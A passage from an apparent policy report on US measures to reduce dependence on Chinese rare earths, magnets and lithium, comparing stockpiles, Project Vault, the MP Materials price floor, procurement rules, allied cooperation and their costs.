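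Congress has since given the stockpile another $2 billion, more than twice the value of the materials it held in 2023. An official at the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the stockpile, said in August 2025 that it held about 50 materials (Bohan, 2025, *DLA R&D's expanded strategic materials program helps reduce critical materials risks*). Officials planned to buy $500 million of cobalt, $245 million of antimony, and a combined $145 million of tantalum and scandium, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Deep Dive. They were only considering buying rare earths, although these are the materials Beijing has used most effectively as leverage.

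The agency also wants to buy about 16,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate for batteries over five years, for up to $300 million, according to E&E News' *Pentagon seeks $300M worth of lithium to stockpile*. At about 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, this would make roughly 26 gigawatt-hours of batteries. American developers planned 24 GW of grid batteries for 2026. If each can run for three hours, the lithium would cover a little over four months of that demand. It would not replace the Chinese plants that turn lithium into battery materials and cells.

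The president can release materials from this stockpile only in a war or a declared national emergency. The stockpile was therefore poorly suited to dealing with the magnet licences of 2025, which hurt carmakers more than the army. Project Vault, which President Trump announced in February 2026, is a separate $12 billion reserve for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal lender, is providing a loan of up to $10 billion, the largest in its history, and private investors are providing most of the rest.

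Under Project Vault, manufacturers choose the materials and grades they want and pay an access fee plus storage and interest costs. CSIS's *Project Vault* compares this to a long-term insurance policy. Each year a company can withdraw a set amount as long as it later replaces what it took, and this rotation keeps old stock from spoiling. In a supply crisis, it can take more. Letting companies choose the materials draws on better information than a government planner would have, because each company knows exactly which grade its machines need.

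Filling the reserve has been slow. In September, the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buy and store minerals for it, according to *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026). In October, Brett Lambert, who chairs the company running the reserve, said the company was talking to more than 70 others. He expected to announce up to $1 billion in loans to a first group of about a dozen manufacturers but would not name them, according to *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026).

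The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* argues that the reserve's three aims conflict. The reserve has to buy many minerals from China to build an emergency stock quickly, but it should pay more for the same minerals elsewhere to create a market outside China. Its third aim, pooling manufacturers' orders so that new mines and refineries can get loans, works badly if every manufacturer wants a different grade. The paper also warns that small suppliers may not be able to afford the fees and that traders may profit from the price swings the reserve is supposed to calm.

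The list of eligible minerals is too long. All 60 minerals on the government's critical list qualify, including copper, which has a large world market that China doesn't control. Sixty days' worth of copper would cost $4.9 billion, which is about 40 percent of the budget and enough to buy 14 years of magnet imports from China.

American weapons makers fear that the reserve will compete with them for scarce metals and push up prices. EXIM replied that the reserve was a "shock absorber", according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). Both could be right, since a reserve raises prices while filling and lowers them when it sells. EXIM's legal authority expires on 31 December, and The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026) reported that Congress had to decide this month whether to renew it. A lapse would stop new lending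 but would probably leave the approved loan in place.

### Why new producers need a guaranteed price

A stockpile eventually runs out, so a buyer that wants lasting protection needs another producer. But a rare-earth plant costs a lot to build and takes years to repay its investors, and the price it can charge depends largely on China. Suppose a new refinery needs $50 a kilogram to cover its running costs and another $40 to repay its loans. If Chinese producers sell at $60, the refinery can keep operating but can't fully repay its lenders. If they sell at $45, it loses money on every kilogram and closes, and the price can then rise again. Lenders know this, so the fear of a price cut can keep a plant from being built even if the cut never happens.

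Molycorp, the previous owner of California's Mountain Pass rare-earth mine, reopened it when prices soared after China's 2010 export restrictions. Prices then fell by more than 80 percent, and in 2015 the company went bankrupt and its investors lost their money. There need not have been a plan to ruin it, since buyers had learned to use less, illegal Chinese mines had kept producing and Beijing had dropped its export quotas.

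A price floor moves this risk to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, the mine's present owner, $110 for each kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide for ten years. When the market price P is below $110, the government pays

110 − P dollars per kilogram.

When the market price is $60, MP receives $50 under the guarantee. MP still has a reason to cut its costs because it keeps the savings. A price cut by Chinese producers no longer bankrupts the company, but it makes the guarantee more expensive.

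Besides the guarantee, the Pentagon bought $400 million of MP's shares and promised that MP's planned 10X plant would be able to sell all its magnets for ten years. Once that plant is running, the government also gets 30 percent of the gain when prices rise above $110. In return, MP stopped selling to Chinese customers, which widened its loss in the third quarter of 2025, according to Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025).

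### MP Materials after a year of price protection

Payments began accruing on 1 October 2025. The floor was 86 percent above the $59 a kilogram that MP had received in the previous quarter, according to The Markets Daily's *Trump's Next Ban*. A year later MP was getting about $100. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company expects the guarantee to add roughly $8 a kilogram in the fourth quarter of 2026. On expected sales of 1,000 tonnes, that would cost the government $8 million for the quarter, compared with $50 million if the market price were $60.

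MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the third quarter of 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier. The price guarantee can't explain all of this growth, because output had already risen 51 percent in the year before the guarantee took effect, to 721 tonnes (MP Materials, 2025). The guarantee more clearly helps finance the next step, a large magnet plant, because few lenders would fund one if the oxide business supplying it might go bankrupt.

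Magnet production is now a tighter constraint than oxide production. Magnets are about 30 percent NdPr by weight, so even if a quarter of the material were wasted, MP's present oxide output would be enough for about 8,700 tonnes of magnets a year, more than the United States imports directly from China. But MP was not due to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors until the fourth quarter of 2026, and shipments to Apple are not due to begin until 2027. The 10X plant, which would raise MP's planned magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, should start up in late 2028.

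MP expected to begin commercial-scale production of dysprosium and terbium in the fourth quarter of 2026, a few months after its original mid-year target. It has several hundred tons of feedstock, but its own ore contains little of either element. The price guarantee covers only NdPr, so it gives other companies no direct reason to separate the heavy rare earths that are hardest to replace.

Other American magnet makers are getting loans instead. In November 2025 the Pentagon conditionally committed $700 million to Vulcan Elements and ReElement Technologies (Jamison, 2025, *OSC Commits $700M to Vulcan & ReElement for NdFeB Magnet Production*). Small Wars Journal cites a count of $10 billion in federal investment in critical minerals between January 2025 and June 2026. A loan helps a company build its plant, but the company still has to repay it if prices collapse, so a borrower without a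 price floor could fail as Molycorp did.

### Rules for military suppliers

A price floor protects the seller but doesn't make anyone buy from it. Procurement rules can, because weapons makers must follow them to win contracts. American law already restricts military purchases of Chinese-made magnets, and from 1 January 2027 the restriction also covers the mining and refining of the rare earths in them. In July 2026 the US government also proposed limiting key materials from China and some other countries in defence supply chains, according to CNA's *US seeks to limit key materials from China* (2026).

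The extra cost should be easy to bear, since the magnets are a tiny part of a missile's price, but finding them is harder. Dak Hardwick of the Aerospace Industries Association said it would be practically impossible for the industry to manage without any waivers, because few manufacturers outside China can make specialised magnets in volume.

Refusing every waiver would stop weapons production and defeat the purpose of the rule, but granting them freely would hurt investors who built plants expecting the ban to create customers. A sensible compromise would be to give each waiver an end date and require the contractor to have ordered from a new supplier.

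China has already banned the sale of dual-use goods to American military users, so the two governments now forbid much of the same trade. The American rule still matters for magnets that arrive inside parts from other countries, and it would keep protecting new suppliers if Beijing lifted its ban. But the armed forces probably use no more than 5 percent of the magnets in the American economy, too few to keep a large magnet industry in business.

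### Pax Silica and allied factories

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make supply chains for chips and AI more secure. By November 2026, 25 members had signed its declaration, including the European Union, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Voice of America. Taiwan, the most important producer of accelerators, is not a formal member. It takes part as a "Non-Signatory Participant" and supports the declaration's principles through a joint statement with the United States signed in January. This means the members, most of which don't recognise Taiwan as a state, don't have to sign beside it.

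The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It does not oblige Japan to sell magnets to an American carmaker in a shortage, or the carmaker to buy them at a higher price beforehand. Deals between two countries have produced firmer promises. In October 2025, for example, the United States and Australia said they would each provide at least $1 billion in financing for mineral projects within six months.

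Members could make Pax Silica more useful by agreeing how to share supplies in a crisis. Japan and South Korea gave up gas cargoes to Taiwan in 2026, though they had no duty to do so. EXIM's chairman has said that Project Vault could eventually admit allied companies. A shared reserve would be cheaper than separate ones if members didn't all need the same material at once. A full Chinese embargo would hit them all at the same time, so they would have to agree on each member's share in advance.

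Most allied plans for batteries and actuators come from companies. South Korea's LG Energy Solution began making iron-phosphate cells for grid storage in Michigan in 2025. These cells replace Chinese-made ones, but most of the world's iron-phosphate cathode material still comes from China. Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean car-parts company, plans to supply actuators for Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, and Germany's Schaeffler has agreed to supply them to several robot makers.

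A government could speed this up by paying the price difference between Chinese and non-Chinese actuators, much as the Pentagon does for NdPr oxide. By Morgan Stanley's estimates, the difference is $36,000 a robot, so supporting 10,000 robots a year would cost $360 million, more than the MP guarantee would cost in a bad year. The subsidy would also be harder to run, because the oxide has a market price and a standard grade, while every robot maker's actuator is different. A promise to buy finished robots made with allied parts would be simpler.

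### Japan after 2010

Japan is the only country that has tried to move away from Chinese rare earths for long enough to show what such policies achieve. In 2011, in the best-known investment of its $1.2 billion programme, a state agency and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million to the Australian company Lynas in return for a long-term supply of rare earths.

Lynas nearly failed in the same price collapse that ruined Molycorp. It survived largely because its Japanese lenders cut its interest rate and gave it more time to repay. The lenders still wanted the rare earths when other buyers had lost interest, and they were not trying to earn the highest return. Their patience protected Lynas from low prices as a price floor would have, though it gave the company less certainty.

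Japan's dependence on China has fallen to 60 percent, by USCC's estimate, a drop of about two percentage points a year. Diversification and stockpiling strengthen each other, because a stockpile lasts longer when it has less lost supply to replace. A buyer that gets 10 percent of its supply from outside China and holds six months of stock can last less than seven months after a total Chinese cut-off. With the same stock, a buyer that gets 40 percent from elsewhere can last ten months.

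Japan had reduced its average dependence on Chinese rare earths, but the hardest part to replace, dysprosium, remained a problem. Lynas's ore is rich in neodymium and praseodymium, and Japanese factories still lacked enough dysprosium from outside China when Beijing tightened its controls in 2026. An American programme that measures only total tonnes of rare earths could also overlook a shortage of a particular element.

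### Cost, speed and coverage

The table compares the main options. Most of the figures come from the calculations above, and the times apply if projects run roughly to plan.

| Policy | Cost | Time to effect | Share of demand covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 22 months' magnets | $640 million once, plus storage | 1–2 years, if China licenses the sales | all direct imports from China for 2 years |
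| Price floor for MP Materials | $30 million a year at a $100 oxide price, $200 million at $60 | more oxide now, magnets in volume from late 2028 | more than direct magnet imports, but little dysprosium |
| Defence procurement rules | small addition to weapons prices | from 2027, with waivers for some years | up to about 5% of American magnet use |
| Investment in allied mines and plants (Japan) | $1.2 billion | about 15 years | about 30% of Japan's demand |
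| Lithium reserve | $300 million | 5 years | about 4 months of new grid batteries |
| Support for allied actuators | $360 million a year | 2–4 years | 10,000 robots a year |

All of these sums are small compared with the chip subsidies described earlier. Because the stockpile works soonest and the price floor lasts longest, it makes sense to use the stockpile to cover the years until magnet production supported by the price floor is large enough.

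### Do the subsidies waste money?

Free-traders object that Americans gain from buying China's cheap magnets and robot parts, which Chinese taxpayers partly subsidize. They also argue that a company that fears a shortage can build its own stockpile. In their view, officials are bad at choosing companies, and the owners and workers who benefit from a subsidy will lobby to keep it after the danger has passed. The US government now owns shares in some of the producers it protects, which makes it harder to let them fail.

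Defenders reply that private buyers give too little weight to the risk of war. When a carmaker closes for lack of magnets, its workers, suppliers and customers share the loss. A carmaker that pays more for Japanese magnets loses sales to rivals in peacetime, and in a war the government may ration magnets among all of them anyway. CFR treats the concentration of supply in unfriendly countries as a market failure, and asks whether the United States should pay to reduce the risk now or pay more later.

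A rough calculation shows how likely a magnet shortage must be to justify a subsidy. American factories make about 10 million vehicles a year. If a shortage stopped a tenth of that production for six months, at $40,000 a vehicle, they would lose $20 billion of output. A $200 million annual subsidy that prevented this would be worthwhile if the chance of such a shortage was above 1 percent a year. Some of those sales would only be delayed, so the true loss might be a quarter as large, which would raise the threshold to 4 percent. China's 2025 controls closed car plants within weeks, so the annual chance of some kind of shortage seems higher than 4 percent, though the chance of one lasting six months may not be.

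Free-traders can propose buying magnets from China and storing them, which is better than doing nothing. At 5 percent interest, a $640 million stockpile costs $32 million a year plus storage. That is about as much as the MP guarantee costs at today's prices and far less than the guarantee would cost at $60. A stockpile is probably the best value for a dispute that ends in a few months. It fails if Beijing refuses to license the purchases or a war outlasts the supply, and it does not develop a workforce that can make magnets.

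The objection is strongest for copper, which the United States can buy from many countries, and weakest for dysprosium and terbium, which it can hardly buy outside China at any price. It is harder to judge for actuators, because their designs may change before a subsidised factory has paid for itself. But if the government waits until the designs settle, Chinese suppliers may already have the volume and experience that make them hard to replace.
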